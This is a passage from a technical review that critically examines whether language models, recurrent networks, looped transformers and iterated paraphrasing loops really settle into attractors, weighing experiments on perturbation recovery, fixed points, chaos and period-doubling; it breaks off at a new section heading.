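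Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the difference as evidence that models suppress interference between features while keeping the features themselves. That would be useful error correction, but it doesn't require an attractor. Tests of attraction that use random pushes may therefore overstate how well a state resists pushes along directions that carry meaning.

### Basins on a sphere

Finlayson and colleagues make the stronger claim that natural hidden states occupy "attracting basins". They tested Llama 3 and 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In their sphere probe, they draw a circle through a hidden state x, centred on the origin, so that every point on it has the same length. They pass the circle through one or more layers and measure, at each angle, how much the vector's length grows and how fast the output moves as the angle changes. Where the output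 moves slowly, neighbouring points on the circle end up relatively close together.

They compared natural hidden states with three kinds of artificial ones. The first kind had random directions and lengths like those of natural states. The second came from shuffling each coordinate among the natural states, and the third were drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the natural mean and covariance. After one layer, speeds near natural and artificial states looked similar. After several layers, a circle through two natural states showed a barrier of high speed between two slow regions, while two shuffled or Gaussian states usually shared one slow region.

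The height of the barrier separated natural pairs from artificial ones with these scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation:

| Model | Natural against shuffled states | Natural against Gaussian states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 | 0.963 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.986 | 0.938 |

The scores come from fresh sets of 128 pairs and are strong evidence that trained layers process natural hidden states differently from other states. However, they measure only how well a barrier identifies natural states, so a displaced state could fail to return even if the score were 1.

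A slow region doesn't necessarily shrink displacements, either. On the original circle, a point moves ‖x‖ per radian. If the output moves 0.5‖x‖ per radian near the natural state, the layers halve small displacements there. If it moves 2‖x‖ per radian near the natural state and 10‖x‖ per radian at the barrier, the graph shows the same kind of basin, but the layers double small displacements near the natural state. Finlayson and colleagues are mainly interested in these relative rates. Their basins are regions of low stretching and need not be basins of attraction.

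The evidence for return comes from how the vectors' length changes across layers. Natural hidden states usually grow moderately at each layer. Artificial ones often shrink at first, then gradually approach the natural growth rate over later layers. New circles drawn at successive layers also show artificial states moving into the low-growth region. This is consistent with error correction, but two hidden states can grow at the same rate and still be far apart. Measuring the distance from artificial states to their nearest natural states at each layer would test the claim more directly.

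The basins do help to control the model. To make Llama continue English text in Chinese, Finlayson and colleagues added a fixed vector pointing from the average English state to the average Chinese one. They then adjusted the size of the push for each token so that the state landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. Compared with the best fixed push, this cut the share of non-Chinese predictions from 8.2% to 6.6% and raised the Chinese share from 74.8% to 77.9% on 10,000 tokens of web text. The boundaries therefore matter for the output, which a descriptive plot alone could not have shown.

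### Shrinking without an attractor

Layers can also undo a displacement because they routinely cancel part of what other layers add. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, the vectors neighbouring layers add to the residual stream had an average cosine of about −0.2, so each layer partly cancelled the one before. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The pattern was absent early in training and emerged during pretraining.

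They then changed the size of one layer's addition and watched the next layer. Doubling the addition made the next layer's output oppose it more strongly. When they removed the addition, the next layer's output could point in the same direction as the missing addition and partly replace it. An observer would see a displaced state move back, as if to an attractor.

Jacobians showed that this response was selective. If a layer responds to a displacement δ by adding λδ, then (1 + λ)δ remains. Among the strongest directions in the previous layer's output, values of λ clustered around −1, where the displacement vanishes, and around 0.5, where it grows by half. Patrawala and colleagues propose, but did not test, that one layer writes several candidate features and the next, using more context, removes those that don't fit. This cancellation cannot explain every plateau, because they did not find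 it in GPT-2, the model in which Heimersheim and colleagues first studied plateaus.

The effect of a push can vanish completely even when there is no attractor. Suppose each layer overwrites the first coordinate with its own constant, such as 3 in one layer and −7 in the next. Two runs that differ only in that coordinate agree after one layer, however large the push, because both receive the same new number. But the coordinate keeps changing from layer to layer, so no value of it is invariant.

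The choice of measure can exaggerate recovery further. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) adds a vector to the hidden states of one sentence in Llama 3.1 8B and reports strong evidence that the residual stream recovers. The cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed states returned towards 1, and the component of their difference along the added vector decayed exponentially over the layers. As the table above shows, the cosine can rise even while the displacement grows. The decay along the added vector is better evidence, but the layers could also produce it by rotating the difference. A 90-degree rotation would remove the component along that vector without making the difference any shorter.

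The same paper shows that the disturbance had effects outside the displaced sentence. When the experimenters moderately displaced the hidden states of one of ten sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence they had changed, it answered correctly in 88% of cases, compared with 10% expected from guessing. In a version with five sentences, every attention head in layer 3 increased its attention most to the displaced sentence, and the accuracy of a prediction read from the last token's hidden state rose from 28% at layer 4 to 72% at layer 20. Attention had thus carried information about the push to another token. Even if the displaced sentence's hidden states had recovered completely, the full state of the model, which includes every token's vector, would still have differed.

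### Concept attractors

Other work starts from many texts on one subject instead of a displaced state. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, by Chytas and Singh, proposes that layers draw the hidden states of prompts about one concept towards a common set. In Llama 3.1 8B, "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" produced nearby hidden states at layer 24. The paper also plots 28 prompts about four fictional worlds with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together, and they form four clusters.

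The mathematical model behind the claim is an iterated function system, a set of maps that each bring points closer together. Applying these maps repeatedly leads from any starting point to the same attractor. In the simplest version, Chytas and Singh fit a single rule h′ = Mh + t that, when repeated, takes prompts from the first layer to the clustered layer. They require M to shrink every distance, so the fitted rule must have exactly one attractor, whatever the data look like. The attractor therefore follows from this requirement and is not a discovery about Llama. Llama itself applies a different rule at each layer and stops after the last one.

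Chytas and Singh measure the clusters by comparing the similarity of states within a concept with that between concepts, and choose the layer that separates the concepts best. But separation can improve because different concepts move apart, even if the states within each concept don't come closer together. Showing contraction would require tracking the absolute distances between prompts on the same concept from layer to layer. The choice of token also matters. Both Tolkien questions end in a question mark, so their last tokens have identical embeddings, and the distance between those two hidden states starts at zero and can only grow from there.

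Chytas and Singh then use the average hidden state of a concept, which they treat as its attractor, to change or filter the model's output:

- *Removing toxicity.* They subtracted the average for toxic texts from every token at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. The toxicity score of its rewritten sentences fell from 71.6 to 37.7, and a score for overlap with reference texts fell from 73.2 to 61.3.
- *Blocking a subject.* They stored averages for fictional authors and blocked any response that was too similar to one of them. On the smallest test set, overlap with the forbidden answers fell from 97.7 to 0.5 with no loss on other questions. On the largest, it was still 19.5.
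- *Translating code.* They added the average for another programming language at layer 19, and the model translated code without an instruction to do so.

These results are useful and show that the averages carry information about concepts. But none of the three applications tests whether a hidden state returns after being pushed away from the average. Blocking a response requires only a similarity score, and adding or subtracting an average is ordinary steering.

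A fourth application is evidence against attraction. Models that describe images sometimes mention objects that aren't there, and Chytas and Singh attribute this to drift from a "visual attractor" towards a text-only one. They reduced the errors by adding the initial visual vector again at every generated token. If the visual set were an attractor, the hidden state would not drift away from it undisturbed or need a push at every token to stay near it, so on this account the set is at best a transient.

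### When a push changes the answer

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) uses the term "attractor" for sequences of tokens. He sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 27 prompts produced at least two correct and two false answers. He copied a hidden state from a false run into a correct one, or the reverse, and let generation continue. At the most effective layers, copying from a false run spoiled 87.5% of correct runs, while copying from a correct run fixed 33.3% of false ones. Akarlar concludes that false answers form a stable basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

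A simpler possible cause of the asymmetry is that the model usually gets these prompts wrong. Without any swap, new samples were correct only 10.4% of the time, so almost any disruption of a correct run could lead to a wrong answer. The experiment tested false runs that received a state from another false run, but it lacked the matching control, in which a correct run receives a state from another correct run. That control would show how often swapping by itself makes a correct answer wrong.

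The samples are also small. Each figure comes from 24 trials on eight prompts, so 87.5% means 21 trials and 33.3% means eight. Akarlar found that correction rose from 12.5% after a swap at one token to 33.3% after swaps at four, and interpreted this as the effort needed to climb out of a deep basin. In another series, though, the same single-token swap at the same layer corrected 29.2% of trials.

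More fundamentally, the swap may change a word, which then stays in the text. If a false run has begun "The capital is" and continued with the wrong city, correcting one hidden state later does not remove that city, and the model will tend to continue consistently with it. A test for attraction would have to edit the text as well, and then check whether the false answer comes back.

### What neuroscientists ask for

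Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with recordings of brain activity, where a stable pattern may come from the network itself or from its input. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) reviews the evidence that can distinguish these two sources. In an attractor network, the activity of many neurons should stay near a small set of states, return to that set quickly after a disturbance, and persist after the input that selected a state is gone. The set and the relations between neurons should also stay the same under different conditions, such as waking and sleep. For example, the activity of the cells that track which way an animal's head is pointing keeps its ring-like structure during sleep, when the head isn't turning.

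In *Discrete attractor dynamics underlies persistent activity in the frontal cortex*, Inagaki, Fontolan and colleagues (2019) tested directly whether neural activity in mice returns after a disturbance. The mice had to remember briefly which of two movements to make. During the delay, activity in a motor area moved towards one of two end points, one for each movement. The researchers briefly disturbed this activity with light. It usually went back to the end point it had been approaching, but sometimes it switched to the other, and the mouse then tended to make the wrong movement.

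Only some of this carries over to a transformer. Low dimension is easy to measure but is weak evidence of an attractor, since a random walk has it too. Persistence without input has no clear counterpart within a single pass, because every layer can attend to the prompt. During generation, an experimenter can test for it by deleting the prompt from the context, recomputing the hidden states from the remaining text and checking whether the pattern continues. Comparing the supposed attractor across topics, languages and prompt formats would correspond to comparing waking with sleep.

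A hidden state pushed during generation can return even without an attractor. Suppose an experimenter displaces one hidden state while the model writes a token, and the chosen token stays the same. If the software then recomputes everything from the text, the displacement disappears at the next step in any model. If it reuses stored results, the displacement can persist in them. For the test to be meaningful, the push therefore has to change the text, or the experimenter has to include the stored results in the state and measure them too.

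One experiment by Finlayson and colleagues resembles the trials in which the mice switched. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and pushed only the first token's hidden state in its reply into the region associated with refusing. The model refused to answer, and the hidden states of later tokens tended to lie in the same region without further pushes. But the text now contained the opening words of a refusal, and those words alone could have kept the model refusing. Writing the same words into the reply without changing the hidden states would test this. The equivalent of the mice's usual recovery would be the model going back to answering the question after a smaller push changed its first few words.

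## Networks whose state is fed back, where attractors can be computed

An ordinary language model feeds back only the token it has chosen, not its hidden state, but some other networks feed back a vector. If everything else that enters the update stays fixed, this vector is the full state, and the network applies the same rule to it at every step. Researchers can then calculate attractors from the rule instead of inferring them from recorded states.

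### Fixed points of recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, each hidden state depends on the previous one and the current input:

hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, xₜ)

Holding x constant makes F an autonomous map, and h is its complete state. In 2013, Sussillo and Barak described a way to find the fixed points of such a map. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied it to networks that judge whether a review is favourable. They set the input to zero, which is very close to the average word embedding, and had an optimizer search for hidden states that minimize

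q = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where N is the number of coordinates. At a fixed point, q is zero.

This search doesn't follow the dynamics, so it can find fixed points on which no run would settle. In the cubic map with attractors at −1 and +1, q is also zero at the repelling point 0. The search can also return a point that isn't fixed but where the state changes very slowly. The map x′ = x + x² + 0.000001 has no fixed point, but at x = 0 its q is 10⁻¹², well below the 10⁻⁸ that Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted for what they call approximate fixed points.

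The second stage, linearization, shows whether such a point attracts its surroundings. Near a fixed point, the Jacobian describes what one step does to a small displacement. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the displacement by λ. If the magnitude of λ is below one, the displacement falls to 37% of its size after

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

steps. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a τ of 1.4 tokens, 0.99 gives about 100 and 0.999 gives about 1,000.

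The main example is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance of its hidden states, and in a plot the state moved towards one end for favourable reviews and the other end for unfavourable ones. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve between those ends. At these points, the slowest direction pointed along the curve and had a τ of about 1,000 tokens, while the next two had a τ of about 100. An average review has about 175 words. Over 175 tokens, a displacement with a τ of 1,000 keeps 84% of its size and one with a τ of 100 keeps 17%, so the state mainly retains its position along the curve. Words such as "amazing" push the state one way and those such as "horrible" push it the other, so its position along the curve amounts to a running count of these words.

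Maheswaranathan and colleagues also tested for attraction directly. They started the network from hidden states chosen at random from those it had visited on test reviews, and gave it no further input. In every case, the state almost stopped moving within a few steps. Together with the eigenvalues, this is good evidence that the curve attracts nearby states, which the PCA plot could only suggest.

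They describe the curve as an approximate line attractor. Because an eigenvalue of 0.999 is slightly below 1, the state could still drift slowly along the curve over many thousands of tokens without input. The claim holds over the length of a review, which is all the task requires. The linear description also holds only for a limited time. It mispredicted each step by about 10%, and the errors built up until a linearized copy of the LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original.

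The same structure appeared in four types of recurrent network and three collections of reviews, although one of the simplest networks also had an unstable oscillation. A count of words ignores their order, so it cannot explain how a network handles "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examines such phrases in an artificial task and again finds a line of slow points with one eigenvalue close to 1. Other eigenvalues correspond to the shorter-lived effects of "not", which applied to the next four words, and "extremely", which applied only to the next one. For N categories, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) gives the general shape as a simplex of N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two categories and a triangle for three.

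### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly before it predicts a token. According to *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), repeating the block L times takes about L times the computation but adds no weights. For a given text, the full state consists of the vectors at all positions, and the update rule is autonomous if the block's other inputs stay fixed.

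Sharing weights does not by itself make a network settle. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi, 2026) trains a model with a random number of repetitions so that any repetition can be the last, and contrasts this with deep equilibrium models, which solve directly for a fixed point. The model keeps about 92% of its accuracy with half the repetitions, so stopping early can work well whether or not the state would eventually reach an attractor.

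Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, has been a common test case. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built it from two opening layers, a block of four layers that repeats and two closing layers. The repeated block computes

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

where e is the output of the opening layers. Because e enters again at every repetition, any fixed point depends on the text, as the resting value of h′ = 0.5h + u depends on a constant u. The starting state s₀ is random, and normally the model draws a new one for each token it writes. An attractor of this loop therefore belongs to the computation of one token and is unrelated to repeated text. Training used 32 repetitions on average, and nothing in the training objective rewarded convergence.

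Geiping and colleagues followed the state at individual tokens and found three patterns. At many tokens, the state converged to a point. At some, such as the "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette, it moved in an orbit. At a few, such as "wrong" in a question about making a bomb, it drifted steadily in one direction, a pattern they call a "slider".

Their convergence plots measure the distance from each state to the state after 128 repetitions, which is treated as the limit. This distance reaches zero at repetition 128 whether or not the state converges. A state that moved one unit in the same direction at every repetition would start 128 units away and appear to approach a limit steadily. Plotting step sizes, or distances to a state much later than the last one plotted, would avoid this problem. The sliders cannot drift forever, because the block rescales its output, which limits the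 length of every vector. An apparent orbit in a PCA plot could also be a slow spiral towards a point.

Restarting the loop from up to five random states gave stronger evidence, because the same tokens showed the same fixed points, orbits or drifts. An attractor claim needs this kind of test, although the published examples cover only a few tokens. Jones, who also studied Huginn, found convergence and an oscillatory instability but no chaos.

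Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits may help with arithmetic and that sliders may count repetitions, but the dynamics alone cannot confirm either idea. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for intermediate reasoning steps in Huginn's hidden states on arithmetic tasks and found little evidence of them. The model also solved significantly more school mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning.

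### When more repetitions make answers worse

If a looped model has reached a fixed point, further repetitions cannot change its answer. Existing models often fail this simple test. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, measured the accuracy of Ouro-1.4B, another looped language model, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems:

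| Model | 2 repetitions | 4 repetitions | 8 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro-1.4B | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| With stability training | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

To find the cause, Yang and colleagues trained small models on the addition of four-digit numbers, using four repetitions of a single layer, and then ran them for longer. The outcome depended on where the layer rescaled its vectors. If it rescaled only the copy that each block reads, the running sum kept growing:

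x′ = x + f(Norm(x))

The paper describes this growth as exponential in one place and linear in another. The formula allows at most linear growth, because the input to f always has bounded length, and so does the vector f adds. When the layer rescaled the sum itself, the states stayed bounded and converged, but often to fixed points that gave wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues say that both kinds of model converge towards an attractor. A state that grows without limit cannot converge to one, although its direction may settle. Their definition requires only that nearby states approach the set. The entire state space meets this requirement, so the definition should also require invariance and minimality.

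Their remedy, called STARS, adds a training penalty based on the spectral radius of the Jacobian, the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues. A fixed point attracts nearby states if the spectral radius there is below one. Finding the fixed point during training would take too much computation, so the penalty uses a rough estimate of the radius at the state the loop reaches after a random number of repetitions. On the addition task, the trained model converged to a fixed point and kept 100% accuracy however many repetitions it ran. In Ouro, the penalty reduced but did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between four and eight repetitions, so some states had not settled by the fourth.

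### Equal accuracy, different attractors

Networks that perform equally well can have different attractors. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained tiny looped transformers, most with a state of 16 numbers, to decide whether an input h was positive or negative. In some trials the input disappeared partway through, and the network had to keep its decision. All fifteen networks in the main comparison reached 100% accuracy. Kim then increased h and followed the fixed point for the wrong decision.

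In some networks, this fixed point vanished in a fold. Adding a constant h to the right-hand side of the cubic map shows how a fold works. As h rises from zero, the attractor near −1 and the repelling point near 0 move towards each other. At h = 0.077 they meet near −0.58 and disappear, and beyond that every start in the region ends on the positive side. Just past the fold, the state moves very slowly through the place where they met, which is called a ghost. The crossing time is proportional to one over the square root of the amount by which h exceeds 0.077.

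Kim predicted this slowing from derivatives of the trained networks, without fitting any numbers. In theory, the crossing time just above the fold, multiplied by how far the largest eigenvalue falls short of 1 at the same distance below the fold, approaches π. Across seven networks, the measured product was 3.146 ± 0.017. If a set of problems varies smoothly in difficulty, the share still unsolved after N repetitions should fall as 1/N², and it did in the networks.

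In another network, the fixed point remained but began to repel nearby states. At h = 0.0386, a complex pair of eigenvalues reached magnitude one, and nearby states started to circle the point about once every 42 repetitions. They stayed bounded without settling until h reached about 0.05, when they moved to the correct decision. In a third kind of network, the fixed point for the wrong decision stayed stable over the whole range of inputs.

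The random initial weights mattered more than the task. Of ten networks that differed only in those weights, five had a fold, one had a state that began to circle, one kept both attractors and three had only one stable state. All ten were perfectly accurate. Apparently a network can hold a decision for the length of a trial without having a separate attractor for each choice. So neither a looped model's architecture nor its accuracy is enough to tell which attractors it has.

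### The soft-token map

An ordinary pretrained language model belongs to this group when it is run as a soft-token map. The loop averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds back the average instead of the embedding of one chosen token. If two tokens have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) and probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the next input is (0.7, 0.3).

Jones studied this loop in most detail in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, whose embeddings have 896 numbers. The model receives a fixed prompt of 37 tokens followed by one vector x, and the map is

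F(x) = Σₜ pₜ(x) eₜ

where eₜ is the embedding of token t and pₜ(x) is its probability. The result then replaces x at the same position, so the text never grows. The rule is autonomous because the prompt and position stay fixed, there is no random draw, and the prompt's own hidden states cannot depend on x, which comes after them. The single vector x is therefore the full state.

The state is also bounded, because a weighted average of embeddings lies within their convex hull. Every token has a probability above zero, so the average never reaches the hull's surface, and the map sends the hull into its own interior. The hull is therefore a trapping region, so we know it contains an attracting set before running the loop. This leaves open whether the set contains fixed points, cycles or chaos, and how many separate attractors it has.

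The derivative of the map has a simple form:

DF = (1/T) Σₚ J

T is the temperature, J is the Jacobian of the transformer from x to the final hidden state, and Σₚ is the covariance matrix of the token embeddings under the current probabilities. This form applies when the model uses the same embeddings for input and output. Otherwise, Σₚ combines the input and output embeddings.

If two tokens have one-dimensional embeddings −1 and +1 and the second token has probability p, the covariance is 4p(1 − p). It is 1 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.04 when one has 99% of the probability. At T = 0.5 and J = 1, a small difference doubles in the first case and shrinks to about 8% of its size in the second. The loop is most sensitive when several tokens with different embeddings each have substantial probability.

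This explains why chaos is unlikely at very high and very low temperatures. When T is very high, 1/T is so small that the map shrinks every distance, and every starting point converges to the same fixed point. As T approaches zero, one token usually takes nearly all the probability, and the covariance falls faster than 1/T rises. In four long series of runs without steering, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, mixed with periodic behaviour.

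The transformer is essential too. If it passed x through unchanged, the example above would become x′ = tanh(2x), which has attractors near −0.96 and +0.96. Jones shows that any such pass-through loop with shared embeddings lowers an energy at every step, which rules out cycles and chaos. The real loop can have both because, with J, the energy does not have to fall at every step.

Jones varied steering strength as well as temperature. The main steering vector was the difference between the average hidden states for eight philosophical sentences and for eight neutral ones. Chaotic runs differed from nearly unsteered ones at the same temperature mainly in the readout, the step from the final hidden state to the averaged embedding. More tokens also competed in chaotic runs than in periodic ones, but Jones does not single this out as the cause. The vector's philosophical content was not important.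 In one comparison, 6.8% of settings were chaotic with the philosophy vector, compared with 7.6% to 12.5% with three random vectors of the same length.

### Which settings are chaotic

Jones counted a setting of temperature and steering as chaotic if its largest Lyapunov exponent, estimated from twin runs, was above 0.001 and the state did not repeat with any period up to 32. In one map of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 30.1% of about 262,000 settings were chaotic by this definition. Raising the exponent threshold to 0.005 lowered the share only to 29.8%. A separately written version of the model gave exponents of 0.098 and 0.354 at two settings, close to the original 0.113 and 0.359.

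Run length mattered much more than the threshold. In the 100,000-step runs mentioned earlier, 49 of the 192 labelled chaotic (26%) turned out to be only transiently chaotic. In a second sample of 192, from another map, 16 (8%) were transient. All but one of the remaining runs kept a positive exponent, though some could still settle later.

Jones examined fifteen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Eleven of the fourteen dense ones (those that use all their weights for every token) showed chaos without steering. With steering, 20.8% of the settings in one map of Llama-3.3-70B were chaotic. Qwen2.5-72B had only a narrow chaotic band, with six confirmed cases among 1,024 settings. The prompt affected where chaos appeared. In the smallest model, all 19 prompts tested produced some chaos, but the chaotic settings for the other 18 overlapped those for the original prompt by only 1% to 37%.

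Chaos arises here through period doubling. As the steering changes, a three-step cycle in which the network writes "The existence" after a blank line doubles to six steps, then 12, 24 and so on. The gaps between successive doublings shrink by a factor that approaches Feigenbaum's constant, 4.6692, as they do in a large class of smooth maps. Jones followed nine doublings, and the last measured factor was 4.6688. Rounding errors would be very unlikely to reproduce this number.

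The model's derivatives can also be used to predict how long its slow passages last. A two-step cycle in which the model writes "is it" disappears in a fold at a certain steering strength. Just beyond that strength, the loop lingers near where the cycle was, as in Kim's networks. Jones made forecasts for 48 passages near four other folds before running the tests. Of these, 42 were correct to within one pass round the cycle, and the other six, all at one fold, were 3% to 5% too long.

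At one setting, Jones also found evidence that a chaotic set attracts other states. Of 512 trajectories, 498 approached the same set and stayed near it, while the other 14 reached a four-step cycle. The four largest exponents were 0.274, −1.052, −1.486 and −1.856 per step. The positive exponent describes separation along the set, and the negative ones are consistent with contraction towards it. Together, these results are much better evidence of an attractor than a positive exponent alone, though Jones describes the set as numerically observed, not proved. Even here, the correlation sum had no straight section from which to estimate a dimension.

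### Coexisting cycles and computer-assisted proofs

The same settings can have more than one attractor. At one combination of temperature and steering, a loop started from the prompt's last token writes "The existence" in paragraph after paragraph, but the same loop started from a state on the two-step cycle writes "is it" indefinitely. Across eight maps made with different starting procedures, both families of behaviour appeared at 9,675 of 49,152 settings, about one in five. A map made from a single starting state would show only one attractor at each of these settings.

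For three cycles, Jones went beyond simulation and proved that they exist and attract nearby states. The proofs use interval arithmetic, in which a computer replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain the exact value. For a cycle of eight steps, the proof proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the eight states very precisely and draw a tiny box around each.
2. Calculate ranges that contain the map and its Jacobian everywhere in the boxes.
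3. Use these ranges to show that the boxes contain exactly one cycle.
4. Check that the first state differs from the states one, two and four steps later, which rules out a shorter period.
5. Show that repeated trips round the cycle shrink every small difference.

A second proof shows that attracting cycles of two and three steps coexist at a single setting. These are attractors by the usual definition, in the full map with all 24 layers and 151,936 possible tokens. The guaranteed neighbourhoods are tiny. For the two-step cycle, the proof covers only starting points within 2⁻⁶⁸¹, or about 10⁻²⁰⁵, of the cycle in every coordinate. Simulated runs reach the cycles from much further away, so the real basins must be larger, but the proofs do not establish how large a perturbation the loop can recover from.

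Jones ran 192 periodic and 192 chaotic loops twice, changing only how the computer grouped the calculations, and therefore the rounding errors. The text changed in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones, so most cycles withstood the change. After injected displacements of 10⁻⁹ or larger, however, more than 10% of the periodic loops also diverged from their undisturbed runs, presumably because some had crossed into another basin.

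The eight-step cycle shows why single steps can be misleading. Each step stretches some small difference, by a factor between 1.2 and 21, but after all eight steps every small difference has shrunk. The largest that can remain is between 6% and 64% of its original size, depending on where in the cycle it began. As in the earlier example with alternating steps, later steps shrink the directions that one step stretches. Over many cycles, the slowest-shrinking difference falls to 1.1% of its size with each cycle, which corresponds to an exponent of −0.56 per step.

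### Repeating text without a repeating state

A soft-token loop feeds back an average over all tokens at each step, but its text shows only the most probable one. The same token can therefore stay the most probable while its probability keeps changing. Using a steering vector for hostility, Jones tested 1,400 settings along one line and found that 182 were chaotic. In 65 of those 182, the text repeated exactly throughout 2,000 steps.

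In the clearest case, the text repeated every seven tokens while the state had a Lyapunov exponent of 0.091 per step. The states formed seven separate groups, one for each position in the cycle. The state moved through these groups in a fixed order but never repeated exactly. At the last position, a double line break was always the most likely token, but its probability varied irregularly between 0.235 and 0.254. With a small enough threshold, a recurrence plot of the states would not show the perfect cycle that appears in a plot of the tokens.

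This cannot happen under greedy decoding when the model recomputes its hidden states from a fixed window of text, because the tokens in that window make up the full state. Whether repeated text implies a repeated state therefore depends on what the loop feeds back.

### How far the results reach

Jones does not claim that ordinary sampled generation is chaotic in this sense. In ordinary generation, the model conditions on a growing text of chosen tokens, whereas the soft-token map keeps one vector after a fixed prompt. As the temperature approaches zero, the map approaches greedy decoding by a model that receives only the prompt and the last token, provided no two tokens tie for the highest probability. The map's cycles need not appear under this greedy decoding. The "is it" cycle, for example, depends on a mixture of competing tokens, and greedy decoding with the same restricted input did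 not produce it at any steering strength Jones tried.

Changing the feedback also changes the dynamics. Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at one-third of the tested temperatures when it read only its last averaged vector, and at more than four-fifths when it read the last 8 or 16. At the smallest tested distance from the "is it" fold, replacing the exact average with the average of eight randomly drawn tokens cut the typical stay near the vanished cycle from 120 steps to about 8.

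Jones also checked whether chaos in the map predicts mistakes in ordinary sampled answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 7.1 percentage points less accurate when the soft-token loop for the same prompt was chaotic. Adjusting for problem difficulty changed the difference to 0.15 points in the opposite direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

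## Claims that rewriting and conversation settle into attractors

Researchers can also feed whole texts back to a model, using its own last output or another model's as its next input. Several groups report that such loops settle into attractors, mostly on the basis of the finished texts, without recording hidden states. Hidden states are less necessary here because the text a model reads is a complete state, while a single hidden state usually isn't. In repeated rewriting, the model normally sees only the latest version, so a fixed rule acts on a state of roughly constant size. In a conversation, the model sees everything written so far, so the state grows with every turn.

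### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. They used 1,000 English sentences, 400 Chinese sentences and 300 English paragraphs, and eight models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o families. In each round, the model produced ten candidate paraphrases at a temperature of 0.6, and the most probable one became the next input.

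The versions did not keep spreading out. Each one tended to resemble the version from two rounds earlier. In one example, the seventh and ninth versions of a sentence about the US Senate differ only in the word "simple", while the eighth uses several different words and phrases. Wang and colleagues measured this with the score

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where Tᵢ is the text after round i. The edit distance d counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

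A text that never changed would score 1, so a high score alone doesn't show a two-step cycle. Better evidence comes from a table of distances between all pairs of rounds, in effect a recurrence plot without a threshold, which shows that even rounds resemble other even rounds and odd rounds resemble other odd rounds. Because the score is an average, it also doesn't show when the repetition begins or how exact it is. A score of 0.8 could come from four early distances of 0.65 followed by perfect repetition, or from a distance of 0.2 in every round.

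The task explains why the period is two. An instruction to paraphrase rules out a fixed point because returning the same text would be a failure, and the previous version is always an acceptable paraphrase of the current one. Wang and colleagues tested this by also showing the model the previous version and requiring the new text to differ from both. The loop then repeated every three rounds. The small number of wordings comes from the model. Over the rounds, each new version became more predictable from the last, and the candidates within a round became more alike.

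The pattern survived when the experimenters picked one of four prompts at random in each round, or alternated between four models, so it does not depend on one exact rule. It also appeared in other tasks. Translation back and forth scored 0.87, although the languages in that task alternate by design. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more, but the alternation persisted until the output became nonsense. Choosing a candidate at random instead of the most probable one weakened the cycle, so part of its strength comes from the selection program.

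Two further experiments on paragraphs changed the prompt or the text:

| Change | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt demanding more varied grammar and syntax | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms, 5% of the text per round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting at random, 5% per round | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words, 5% per round | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the small effect of synonyms to the strong pull of an attractor, but the score could stay high even if the loop never recovered from the edits, because it compares each text only with an earlier text from the same disturbed run. If a loop alternated perfectly between two sentences and every edit survived, each version would differ from the one two rounds earlier by about two rounds of edits, or 10% of the text, and the score would still be about 0.9. The actual drop was only 0.04, which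 may mean that the model undid some of the synonyms. One could test for recovery by editing the text once, letting the loop run undisturbed, and checking whether it returns to the original pair of versions or settles on a new pair.

The experiment also does not show how large each cycle's basin is. Because paraphrasing preserves meaning, different sentences lead to different cycles, so running the loop on a thousand sentences does not test one attractor from a thousand starting points. Starting the loop from several human paraphrases of the same sentence would test whether they end in the same pair.

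### Chains of rewriting

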